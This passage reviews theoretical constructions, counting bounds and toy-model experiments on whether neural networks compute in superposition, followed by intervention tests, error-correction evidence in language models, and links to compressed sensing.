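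The modified construction suppresses this noise with the flat part of the ReLU. Small disturbances must have no effect on a circuit while it is inactive, which in practice means giving its neurons a negative bias. A large neuron used only by inactive circuits then stays at exactly zero, so noise can pass only through the neurons that the s active circuits use. Linsefors and Bushnaq also choose the copies so that any two neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. They reshuffle this assignment at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

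The remaining noise can be estimated in a few steps. Suppose each small neuron has r copies.

1. Corresponding neurons in two circuits share a copy with probability of about r²b/d. A shared copy changes the average by 1/r of the signal.
2. The mean squared leak from one active circuit into another circuit is therefore (r²b/d) × (1/r²) = b/d. The leak from all s active circuits is sb/d.
3. In the next layer, each of roughly T inactive circuits passes on a fraction b/d of its squared noise. An active circuit receives T × (b/d) × (sb/d) = sTb²/d².
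4. Every further layer adds about the same amount, so the typical noise in layer l is √((l − 1)sTb²/d²).

For example, suppose a network with 1,000 neurons per layer contains 1,000 circuits, each with four neurons per layer, and three of the circuits are active. Ignoring constant factors, the noise is about 0.22 times the signal in layer 2 and 0.66 times the signal in layer 10. Without the suppression, the noise would double at every layer and reach 56 times the signal by layer 10.

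Noise in the active circuits still accumulates, though slowly. The construction can reset an inactive circuit to zero, but it has no standard value to reset an active one to. It therefore meets the condition of bounded error only up to a certain depth, unless the circuits correct their own errors. The calculation also assumes that different circuits have unrelated weights. If many circuits do similar things, their errors may add up systematically instead of partly cancelling.

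This noise first appears in the second layer. Even when only one circuit is active and its first layer is free of error, some of its signal comes back through the inactive circuits in layer 2. A toy network with a single computing layer therefore can't show whether networks learn to control this noise. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that circuits in such networks were confined to a few neurons each only when noise was added to the inputs.

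Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that T can be at most about d²/(s²b²), again up to logarithms, if every circuit is to be accurate on every input. Counting the copies leads to a similar limit. Each small neuron's copies are chosen from d/b large neurons, and no two circuits may use the same pair of them, so r(r − 1) can be at most about (d/b)²/T. This allows eight copies in the example above, but only about s copies when T reaches d²/(s²b²). A circuit that shares one copy with each of the s active circuits then has an error about as large as the signal. This limit matters in practice. *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post that assigns neurons in this way, spreads the signal marking a circuit as active over six pairs of neurons, because the method allowed no more at the sizes chosen.

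Bushnaq and Mendel doubted that any construction could do fundamentally better because, in their words, there is "no superposition in parameter space". Specifying an operation takes some minimum number of bits, and the large network's parameters have to hold the bits for all the operations.

### Counting the possible functions

Adler and Shavit turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They consider a network with fixed wiring whose weights can be set to compute any function in some family. Different functions need different weights, so a network with B bits of weights can compute at most 2ᴮ functions, and a family of N functions requires at least log₂ N bits.

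The simplest family is the set of all permutations of m features. One permutation, for example, puts feature 1 where feature 37 was. With 1,000 features, there are 1,000! permutations, so the weights need at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, bits. In general, log₂(m!) grows in proportion to m log m. Similarly, any m′ different pairwise ANDs can be listed in m′! orders, so for the family of all ordered lists of m′ ANDs, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits.

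The bound on bits gives a bound on neurons once the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so the total number of bits is proportional to d², and d must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Permuting a million features requires about 18.5 million bits in the weights. With 8-bit weights, the width must be at least 1,520 for a single layer and at least 760 for four layers. Unlike the bound on neurons, the bound on bits doesn't depend on depth or precision, and it holds for every activation function and wiring pattern, and even for programs that aren't neural networks.

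Permuting features involves no nonlinear function, so it would not count as computation under the first of the five conditions. But specifying a permutation takes about as many bits as specifying a list of ANDs. The bound therefore measures how many bits it takes to specify which inputs go to which outputs, and doesn't depend on whether a neuron can combine its inputs nonlinearly.

Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit extend the argument to designs that are wrong on some inputs. Counting all the functions no longer works, because one set of weights can serve several functions that differ on only a few inputs. If a design must be right on at least 90% of inputs, one set of weights can serve two functions only if they disagree on at most 20% of inputs, since its output can differ from each function on at most 10%. It is therefore enough to count a large set of functions in which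 every pair disagrees on more than 20% of inputs. For permutations and ANDs, the bound is still of order m′ log m′ bits.

The theorem applies to designs that can compute any member of the family, not to a network built for one function. For example, the identity is one of the permutations, and a network built only to leave every feature in place needs no adjustable weights. Similarly, most long strings of digits have no short description, but a string of a million zeros does. The bound doesn't apply to U-AND either, because U-AND is a single function.

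If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the number of bits an error-free design requires falls to about m′ log(M/m′), where M = m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. This is still proportional to m′ when m′ is half of M, but it is zero when m′ equals M, because there is only one way to choose all the pairs.

A trained network also computes one particular function, so the theorem doesn't directly limit it. But the bound holds for almost every function in the family, so a network can be smaller than the bound only if its function has a short description, as it might if the features combine according to a few general rules. If a network has learned a long list of unrelated facts, such as which person goes with which city, the bound is probably a realistic estimate of the size it needs.

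### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also show how to compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, within a factor of about √log m′ of the minimum. Their construction gives each output a codeword, whereas U-AND gives each input feature a codeword and reads the AND of two features where their codewords overlap. For example, the output "French recipe" gets a small random set of neurons, each with a bias of −1 and connections from both "French" and "recipe". Each neuron in the set then has the value 1 if both features are active and 0 if only one is.

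Different outputs still share neurons. Suppose the codeword for "French recipe" consists of neurons 3, 17 and 42, and neuron 17 also belongs to the codeword for "English poem". A French poem activates "French" and "poem", which both feed neuron 17, so neuron 17 fires although neither AND is true. Neurons 3 and 42 stay at 0, so the average over the "French recipe" codeword is 1/3. A threshold at 1/2 turns this into 0, the correct output. Actual codewords have on the order of log m′ neurons, so an accidental overlap has less effect.

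After each computation, the network averages over the codewords to get a separate estimate for every feature, encodes the results again for the next computation and applies thresholds. The averaging and encoding are consecutive linear steps, so they can be combined in advance into a single d × d matrix. The network therefore doesn't need a wide layer to hold the separate estimates, and no layer has more than d neurons. The thresholds restore the compressed code exactly, so the next computation starts without any error, and these blocks of layers can be chained to any depth.

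The width of about √m′ comes from the short codewords. In the simplest case, permuting m features, suppose each codeword contains about log m of the d neurons. Each neuron then belongs to about m log m/d codewords. The estimate for an inactive feature is zero unless its codeword shares a neuron with that of an active feature. This happens with probability about log²m/d, and the estimate is then about 1/log m. Multiplying these three quantities gives a noise of about m log²m/d² in each neuron, which stays constant if d grows as √m log m. U-AND can't use such short codewords because it needs every two codewords to share neurons, which requires at least about √d neurons per codeword. This is one reason the sparse U-AND construction needs a width of about m^(2/3) when its inputs are compressed.

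Output codewords work badly for an input that takes part in very many ANDs. If "French" were part of 10,000 of them, with 20 neurons per codeword and 20,000 neurons in all, it would feed practically every neuron. Whenever the text was in French, the bias of −1 would be cancelled nearly everywhere, and any second feature would make neurons fire for ANDs that are false. Adler and Shavit therefore call an input heavy if it takes part in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, which is about 32 when m′ is a million, and light otherwise. They handle the ANDs in three groups:

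- ANDs of two light inputs use output codewords.
- ANDs of two heavy inputs use a reusable codeword for each input, as in U-AND. This is affordable because there can't be many heavy inputs.
- ANDs of a heavy and a light input need a further division into two cases and a special gate that detects when two heavy inputs are active together.

For two active features, this construction meets all five conditions except the last, since nobody trained it. With s active features, the width grows by a factor of about s2ˢ log m. The s2ˢ part alone is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten. In Hänni and colleagues' claim about circuits, the width grows only as s².

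Some sparsity assumption seems unavoidable. Adler and Shavit point out that if a single layer could compute m′ ANDs on arbitrary inputs with substantially fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, the orthogonal vectors conjecture would be false. This conjecture in complexity theory is, roughly, that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection much faster than by checking every pair.

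### Storing and computing

If a design of width d needs on the order of m′ log m′ bits to compute m′ functions and has on the order of d² bits, it can compute at most about d²/log d functions. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with d.

The gap between storing features and permuting them is large even at moderate widths. In 10,000 dimensions, a standard estimate for random directions guarantees that at least 7 × 10¹⁰ of them fit with pairwise overlaps below 0.1. With three features active, the interference is then at most 0.3, so a threshold can still separate active features from inactive ones. For a single layer of 8-bit weights, the counting argument limits a design of this width to permuting about 34 million features. Doubling the width to 20,000 raises the storage bound to about 5 × 10²¹, but the permutation bound to only about 126 million.

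The gap exists because the activations have to encode only which features are active on the current input, while the weights have to encode the inputs of every function, including those that output zero on that input. Identifying s active features out of m′ takes about s log₂ m′ bits, which is small when the features are sparse. Specifying the inputs of every function takes about m′ log₂ m′ bits, regardless of sparsity.

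The comparison somewhat favors storage because it doesn't count the parameters needed to encode the features and read them out. Separate readout vectors for 7 × 10¹⁰ features would together need far more parameters than the layer has. But Adler and Shavit's bound doesn't count the parameters of a fixed code either, so the two figures are comparable in that respect.

A network's capacity to store features is therefore separate from its capacity to compute with them, and claims about the two need separate evidence. A layer might have room for billions of features while the network can compute with only millions of them, so evidence that features overlap does not show that a network computes with all of them. Similarly, a possible precursor, such as a theory of how many patterns an associative memory can hold, need not include any claim about computation.

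The lower capacity is good news for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer can store and compute with d² features, up to logarithmic factors, and suggest looking for about that many. Shi and colleagues caution that the estimate is informal, not a theorem. Adler and Shavit's bound points to a similar number, but only for functions without a short description.

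### Why the published widths can't be ranked

The constructions and bounds differ in the functions computed, the accuracy required and the resources counted. Widths in the table omit constant factors, and those marked with a tilde (~) also omit logarithmic factors.

| Task | Source | Accuracy | Active at once | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features | Classical result | Each readout within a fixed error | Fixed number of features | log m′ |
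| All pairwise ANDs of m features on separate inputs | Hänni and colleagues | Each readout within ε | Fixed number of features | log⁸m/ε² |
| The same with compressed inputs | Hänni and colleagues | Each readout within ε | Fixed number of features | ~m^(2/3) in the abstract, ~√m/ε² in the theorem |
| Deep circuit with m gates per layer | Hänni and colleagues | Small error on all but a negligible fraction of inputs | At most s gates per layer | ~m^(2/3)s² |
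| T circuits with b neurons per layer | Linsefors and Bushnaq | Error below the signal, growing slowly with depth | s circuits | ~sb√T |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | Adler and Shavit | Exact | Two features | √m′ log m′ |
| Lower bound for the same task | Adler and Shavit | Some wrong inputs allowed | Two features | √(m′ log m′) |

Shi and colleagues, who compare most of these results, warn that the widths don't form a hierarchy. The width m^(2/3) shows why. Adler and Shavit write it as m′^(2/3) and conclude that their own √m′ log m′ is better. The comparison is fair for a deep circuit, where each layer computes about as many gates as it has inputs, so m′ is about m. But for U-AND, m′ is about m²/2, so m^(2/3) is roughly m′^(1/3), which is smaller than Adler and Shavit's lower bound.

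The results are compatible because a U-AND layer only makes the AND of every pair available. Its readouts then select the ANDs that the next layer needs and send each to the right place, and the U-AND theorem does not count the readouts toward the network's size. Adler and Shavit require the chosen ANDs to come out in a fixed compressed code, ready for the next layer, so their network has to do this routing with its own weights. If the network after a U-AND layer had to be able to select any list of ANDs in any order, its weights would need the same m′ log m′ bits.

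## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Hänni et al. and Adler and Shavit designed the weights of their networks rather than training them. Researchers have mostly used toy models, which are small enough to analyze in detail, to study whether gradient descent finds such weights. Training sometimes produces neurons that compute many functions at once, but this depends heavily on how the training penalizes errors. For language models, the evidence so far is only indirect.

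### A network that computes absolute values

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained an early example of a network that computes in superposition. Its input has 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1, and it has to output the absolute value of every feature. It has one hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons if features don't share them, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. A smaller network with three features and six neurons learned to use two separate neurons for each feature in exactly this way.

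In the larger network, each neuron represented one feature when features were often active. Once features were sparse enough, each neuron represented several, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while less important ones shared neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly always come from one feature, and its weaker activations come from a mixture. Researchers have seen the same pattern in language models.

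In one of these networks, Elhage and colleagues found a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2) for two features a and b. It sends half its value to the output for |a| and twice its value to the output for |b|.

- If only a is active, with value 1, the neuron's value is 2. The output for |a| is 1, which is correct, but the output for |b| is 4 when it should be 0.
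- If only b is active, with value −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. The output for |b| is 1, which is correct, and the output for |a| is 0.25 when it should be 0.

With equal weights, each of the two false outputs would be 1. Unequal weights make one smaller and the other larger, and their product stays at 1. A second neuron suppresses the larger one. Whenever a is positive, this neuron subtracts a large amount from the output for |b|, and the ReLU at the output turns the negative result into 0. When both features are active, this subtraction may also remove the correct output for |b|.

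This network meets only some of the five conditions. It has a single computing layer, and its inputs and outputs are not compressed. The number of functions is also less impressive than it looks, because each feature counts only 0.8 times as much in the training loss as the one before it. The first 20 features therefore carry about 99% of the total weight, and a network that gave dedicated neurons to those 20 and ignored the other 80 would eliminate nearly all of the loss.

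The experiment also didn't measure how much the network gained by sharing neurons. Superposition appeared when the features became sparser, but making them sparser also changes the task, so Elhage and colleagues warned against comparing the losses of networks trained at different sparsities. A fair test would hold the sparsity fixed and compare the trained network's loss with that of the best network that doesn't share neurons.

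### The compressed-computation dispute

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a toy model they called compressed computation. They built it to test methods for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina and colleagues, describes the model and explains its apparent success.

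The model has 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1, and 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix gives each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and add their results to it, while a residual connection carries the original vector past them unchanged. For each feature x, the network must output x + ReLU(x). The residual connection already supplies x, so it seems the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

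If each neuron computes only one function, 50 neurons can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The squared error on an ignored feature averages 1/6 when the feature is active, because ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 over positive values and is 0 over negative ones. Averaged over all 100 features, this naive solution has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. When features were rarely active, the trained network had a lower loss than the naive solution and responded about equally well to all 100 features. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

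Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection. There is room for 100 directions at right angles in 1,000 dimensions, but random directions still overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The value that the residual connection delivers for one feature therefore contains about 3% of every other active feature, with random signs. The desired output doesn't contain these admixtures, so the neurons also have to cancel them. The task is mathematically the same as training the 50 neurons, without any residual connection, on the target

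y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes the other features into each output.

Several experiments suggest that the advantage comes from M. With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse features did no better than the naive solution. When a network trained with M was trained further without it, the loss immediately returned to the naive level, so M had not just helped training find a solution that would also work without it. A random M worked too, and the loss fell as its entries grew to about 0.03, then rose.

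The mechanism is not yet fully understood. A hand-built solution derived from M reproduced the shape of the loss curve but not the trained network's low loss. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single training runs, without error bars. Even so, the advantage disappears at M = 0, which is enough to undermine the original claim.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

Sharing neurons between features could hardly have lowered the squared error for this kind of network, so the lack of a shared solution at M = 0 doesn't show that training failed to find one. To see why, suppose there are two features and one neuron, and only one feature is active at a time, always with value 1. The neuron can respond only to x₁, or it can respond to both features and send half of its value to each output.

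| Solution | Active feature | Outputs | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve x₁ alone | x₁ | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve x₁ alone | x₂ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share | x₁ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Share | x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Over the two inputs, the squared errors add up to 1 for either solution, even though sharing replaces one large error with several smaller ones. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, small errors count for much less, so sharing reduces the total from 1 to 1/4.

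The same holds for 100 features and 50 neurons. When a single feature is active with a positive value v, the network's output is v times a vector that depends only on which feature is active. Let A be the matrix with these 100 vectors as its columns. A perfect network would have A = I, the identity matrix. But A is the product of a 100 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 100 matrix, so its rank is at most 50. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared entries of A − I must then add up to at least 50. The naive solution reaches exactly 50, since 50 of its columns match those of I and the other 50 each add a squared error of 1. So no network of this kind can do better than the naive solution with one feature active, however it shares its neurons among the features.

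The naive solution's advantage comes from inputs with several active features. If each feature uses several neurons, a negative value on one feature can cancel part of a positive value on another in the neurons they share. The naive solution avoids this because its features share no neurons. Training on squared error therefore favors computing half the features and ignoring the rest.

The argument depends on the outputs being linear. The absolute-value network was also trained on squared error, but its output passes through a ReLU with a trainable bias, which can remove many small errors. Sharing can then reduce the total error. The argument is also consistent with the U-AND theorem, which limits the error of each readout separately. With half a million readouts, small individual errors can still add up to a large total squared error.

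The same reasoning suggests why the mixing matrix helped. With M in the target, A has to approximate I + M instead of I. All 100 directions count equally in I, so a rank of 50 always loses half of the total. In I + M, some directions count more than others. If M is a random symmetric matrix with entries of about 0.03, the strengths range from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Fifty neurons can cover the strong directions, and leaving out the weak ones adds less error.

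A rough calculation that ignores restrictions on the signs of the weights gives a minimum loss of about 0.063 when the entries are about 0.028, compared with a loss of 0.083 for M = 0. The trained networks did best with entries close to this size. The calculation also fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons mostly read and write along the 50 strongest directions. On this account, the network beat the naive loss because the accidental overlaps in its embedding made half of the directions less important.

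### Training on the fourth power of the error

If squared error is the obstacle, a different loss might produce a different network. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the 50 neurons to minimize the fourth power of the error. Each of the 100 features was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers, so the dispute is largely researchers correcting their own work.

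Under squared error, the network again served half the features and ignored the others, but changing the loss to the fourth power of the error was enough to make it serve all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect. Measured by the fourth-power loss, the naive solution was 28 times worse than the trained network, a variant that adds a constant to the ignored outputs was 26 times worse, and a random network was 56 times worse.

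Each feature has large positive input weights (about 0.34) to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword, and small negative weights (about −0.02) to all the others. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. A positive feature value switches on the neurons in its codeword, and a negative value leaves them at zero, as the ReLU function requires. The output weights nearly equal a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the standard approximation when a linear map has no exact inverse. The network reads each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

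Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this interpretation by moving the activations that one feature produced on its codeword to another feature's codeword of the same length. In every case, the second feature then had the largest output. The choice of neurons therefore determines which feature has the largest output, and the exact activation values matter little.

They also rebuilt the network from only the list of codewords and three numbers: one value for the large weights, one for the small weights and one for the scale of the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. Codewords designed by hand to overlap as little and as evenly as possible did about as well, at 1.12 times, while random codewords with no control over their overlap gave 1.90 times the trained loss. So other codewords can work about as well as the ones the network learned, but large overlaps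 increase the loss. Part of the remaining difference is unexplained. Neurons in more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which may compensate for their heavier use, but this pattern accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in the large weights.

The codewords resemble those in the sparse U-AND construction, but this network applies a ReLU to each continuous feature separately rather than combining features.

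How well the network performs depends on how error is measured. Its outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 where a perfect ReLU would have a slope of 1. Given this slope and the rank limit of 50, the squared entries of A − I must add up to at least 69, compared with 50 for the naive solution. The shared network's squared error is therefore at least 38% higher than the naive one's when a single positive feature is active. Most of this error comes from leakage into the outputs of inactive features. When one feature has value 1, the other 99 outputs are typically off by about 0.08. The paper's feature-by-feature comparison looks much more favorable, but it leaves out this leakage because it includes only inputs on which the feature in question is positive.

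Neither measure is obviously right for a layer inside a language model, because the model is trained on its final predictions, and an error in the layer matters only as much as it harms those. If later layers can filter out many small errors but can't recover a completely missing feature, the fourth power is the better approximation. That would favor sharing in language models too. This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

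The experiment also provides little evidence about compressed inputs and outputs. In the main version, every feature has its own input and output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same solution when they embedded the features in 1,000 dimensions, but that is more than enough room for 100 features. When they compressed the features into 50 dimensions, they checked only how evenly the error was spread. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.20 times its average, compared with 0.03 in the main network and about 1 in the naive solution. An evenly spread error is weak evidence by itself, since a network that always outputs zero would also have a perfectly even error. They describe this result, and a similar one with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, only as indications.

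### Other codes that training finds

Sharing isn't limited to the ReLU task, but other tasks lead to different codes. Newgas trained a network on U-AND with 100 inputs, three active at a time. Its 1,000 neurons feed a linear readout that has to produce all 4,950 ANDs, so there are about five functions per neuron. With three active inputs, three of the ANDs are true, 291 have one active input and 4,656 have none. Newgas weighted the loss so that these three kinds of case counted equally, because otherwise a network could get a low average error by always answering 0.

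The network learned the dense circuit with two weight values, not the sparse code that Hänni and colleagues had proposed. It still used this circuit with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own. Besides the lower noise, one reason may be that training penalized large weights, which encourages a network to spread each computation across many neurons.

The circuit disappeared when more inputs were active. With about ten or more active inputs, training sometimes produced networks that output roughly 0.4(xᵢ + xⱼ) as the AND of inputs i and j, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. This function is linear, so these networks were in effect not computing ANDs. Among multiples of xᵢ + xⱼ, 0.4 gives the best approximation to AND when the cases with neither, one or both inputs active count equally.

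It is also unclear how much the first layer had to learn. When Newgas froze its weights at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Training the readout alone therefore gives most of the performance. The readout has about five million weights for the 4,950 pairs. The experiment shows that shared neurons are easy to use when a later layer has that many weights, but a real network's next layer doesn't have a separate readout for every possible pair.

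A network that needs only certain ANDs can be more selective. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on Boolean formulas built from ANDs of two inputs. From the signs of the weights, they identified groups of neurons that each serve a particular AND. Both inputs of the AND connect to its group, and different groups overlap. So training can find something like the output codewords in Adler and Shavit's construction, at least in small networks. Their definition of computing in superposition is fairly generous, though. It requires only that a layer have fewer neurons than output features, not that its inputs be compressed or that it reach any particular accuracy.

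Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found sparse codewords in another task. A small ReLU network had to indicate which few tokens were active in a vocabulary much larger than the network's internal dimension, giving each active token the same output whatever its input value. The trained network resembled a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set of items compactly. A Bloom filter assigns each possible item a few positions in a list of bits and sets those positions to 1 when the item is in the set. To look up an item, one checks whether all of its positions are 1.

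For example, suppose there are 100 positions, each token has ten of them, and three tokens are active. The active tokens together fill about 26 positions. The probability that all ten of an inactive token's positions are filled by accident is about 0.26¹⁰, or roughly one in a million, so the filter is very reliable even though tokens share positions. In Gibson's network, the neurons correspond to the positions, and a linear readout adds up the evidence for each token.

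This task is closer to classification than to the ReLU task, because the network only has to identify which features are present. Still, both networks use sparse codewords, and some of the variation in their weights remains unexplained. Gibson cautions that the account of the mechanism is incomplete and that we can't directly infer what larger models do from such a small network.

Trained networks may also use codes that nobody has yet described. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a small network had to memorize a table of random bits, with too few dimensions to treat every entry separately. It stored about 2 bits per parameter over a reasonable range of sizes and spread the solution over all its neurons. The best construction the experimenter could find stored only 1.58 bits per parameter. This difference doesn't establish that the network uses a better form of superposition,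 because without an account of the mechanism, one can't tell which functions its neurons compute.

None of these experiments shows several layers computing in superposition one after another, so none tests whether training can control the noise that builds up from layer to layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks as an open question and ask whether anything like error correction would appear in them.

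### When a function is readable but not used

The experimenter chooses which functions a toy model has to compute, but researchers have to discover which ones a language model computes, usually with a probe. Suppose a probe on a layer's neurons correctly identifies French recipes, which are the AND of "the text is in French" and "the text is a recipe". According to the theorem of Hänni and colleagues, a wide random layer already makes every such AND readable, so the probe could succeed even if the model had never learned anything about French recipes in particular.

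In Newgas's frozen-layer example, the readout had learned the function, and the layer had only mixed its inputs in a way that kept the necessary information. A probe is also a trained readout, so it may itself compute some of what it appears to detect in a network.

A simple control is to replace the layer's weights with random ones of the same size and train a new probe. If the new probe does just as well, the original result is not evidence about what the layer learned. If it does worse, the layer has probably made this AND easier to read than chance would. Even then, the rest of the model may not use the AND. Shi and colleagues write that showing a model relies on a function requires evidence about what happens downstream.

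Such evidence requires changing the supposed function and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. For the French recipe, the experiment could go as follows.

1. Fit three linear readouts, r₁ for "French", r₂ for "recipe" and r₃ for their AND.
2. Take texts that are French recipes, and find the smallest change δ to the neurons' activations for which r₃ · δ = −1 while r₁ · δ = r₂ · δ = 0. This removes the AND but leaves the readings for "French" and "recipe" as they were.
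3. Check whether the model becomes worse at predicting words that are specific to French recipes, such as the French abbreviation for "tablespoon", while its predictions for other French texts and other recipes stay much the same.
4. Make the opposite change in French texts that are not recipes, and check whether the model starts to expect such words.
5. Repeat the experiment with equally large changes along the readouts of unrelated ANDs, because any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model's predictions somehow.

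The last step is especially important in superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 independent directions, so changing the readout of one AND also changes the readouts of many others. We can attribute the effect of δ to the French recipe only if that effect is much more specific than the effects of the control changes.

If the experiment succeeded, it would show that the model uses this AND, but not that it computes in superposition, since the AND might have its own neuron. Showing computation in superposition would require evidence that the model uses many functions and that they outnumber the neurons computing them. Counting all these functions in a large model is currently unrealistic. A more practical test would start from neurons that appear to serve several functions. If the code is shared, switching off one such neuron should slightly weaken all of its functions, and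 the size of each function's codeword should predict by how much. Switching off a whole codeword should remove one function and only weaken the others.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's codeword swap is an intervention of this kind, and it worked because they knew all 100 features of their toy network in advance. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for a language model. As of October 2026, no one has directly demonstrated that a full-scale model computes more functions than it has neurons and uses the results.

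### Error correction in language models

Computing in superposition over many layers seems to require error correction, and the closest evidence from language models is about this error correction. In the constructions, the errors that matter are errors in feature values, so we would expect a network that computes in superposition to respond differently to disturbances along feature directions than to those along arbitrary directions.

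*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this prediction by adding disturbances to the activations that language models pass from layer to layer. Earlier studies found that small disturbances have little effect on a model's output, but that the effect rises sharply beyond a certain size. The new test examines the shape of the region in which disturbances are harmless. If the model corrects each feature separately, the error it can tolerate on one feature should not depend much on the error on another, so the harmless region, plotted along two feature directions, would look more like a square than a circle. If only the total size of the disturbance mattered, the region would be round.

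They found the predicted effect for directions obtained by contrasting a model's activations on different inputs. The effect was weaker for directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. It was absent for random directions and for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* also reports that, in a toy model with known features, the effect weakened as the tested directions moved further from the true feature directions.

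This is better evidence than a tolerance for small disturbances, which many kinds of network might have. A network that gives special treatment to the directions that independent methods identify as features is at least doing something the theory predicted. But although computing in superposition requires error correction, a network with error correction may only be storing features in superposition and cleaning them up before reading them. It could even have a dedicated neuron for every nonlinear function it computes. The test measures how the model treats existing features and doesn't count the functions computed from them.

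The test has also given a negative result. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes applying it to directions that the J-lens, a method from the AI company Anthropic, found in the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The directions didn't show the effect, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded that these directions are probably not aligned with the model's features. That conclusion is reasonable if the model corrects all of its features in the same way. If it corrects only some of them, the J-lens directions could still be features that the test can't detect.

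## Did compressed sensing and sparse coding already say this?

Compressed sensing and sparse coding describe storage in superposition almost completely, and both are much older than the 2022 hypothesis. Their main aim is to recover sparse features from a compressed code. Some work in signal processing and machine learning uses the compressed data directly, without recovery, so it is more likely to contain a precursor of computation in superposition. It comes close, but the functions it computes are linear up to a final threshold, and every function needs its own threshold.

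### Recovering a sparse vector from a few measurements

Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues (2010), in *Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements*, trace compressed sensing to work by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao and by David Donoho. The signal, for example an image or a radio recording, is a list x of m numbers, of which only s are nonzero. Instead of recording all m numbers, a sensor records d weighted sums of them,

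y = Φx,

where Φ is a matrix with d rows and m columns, usually filled with random numbers. This is the formula for storage in superposition under other names. The columns of Φ are the feature directions and y is the vector of activations.

Since d is smaller than m, infinitely many signals give the same measurements. Compressed sensing chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the measurements are (0.6, 0.8). The third feature could be active with value 1, or the first two could be active with values 0.6 and 0.8. The absolute values sum to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so compressed sensing chooses the first. Taking the dot product of the measurements with each direction separately would give 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features would seem active.

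The central theorem is that about s log(m/s) measurements are enough, up to a constant factor. For a million features with ten active, s log(m/s) is about 115. The proof needs Φ to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors,

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²,

for some small δ. Two signals with s nonzero entries each differ in at most 2s places. If Φ preserves the length of every vector with up to 2s nonzero entries, it can't map two different signals to the same measurements, because their difference would then have length zero.

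Finding the smallest sum of absolute values takes an optimization procedure, which is far more than one layer of a network can do. Shi and colleagues show that a single linear map that recovers every combination of s active features needs a width that grows nearly as s², while sparse optimization needs a width that grows as s, up to a logarithmic factor. If 100 of a million features are active, and we ignore constants, the linear map needs 10,000 dimensions and sparse optimization needs about 920.

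Because the decoders of compressed sensing are more powerful than a network's readout, any limit on them also limits the network. Elhage and colleagues use this to bound the amount of superposition in their toy models. If each of the m features is active with a fixed probability p, about pm are active at once. The required width is then of order pm log(1/p), so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. At p = 0.001, this allows about 145 features per dimension, again ignoring constants. The exponential storage capacity described earlier depends on keeping the number of active features fixed as m grows.

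Researchers had also applied compressed sensing to neural networks before 2022. *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing* (Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2010) analyzed recurrent networks that keep a compressed trace of a sparse sequence of inputs. If a linear network multiplies its state by a matrix W at every step and adds the new input along a fixed vector v, an input x from k steps ago contributes xWᵏv to the current state. Each past time step has its own direction, Wᵏv, and the state is a sum of these overlapping directions with sparse coefficients.

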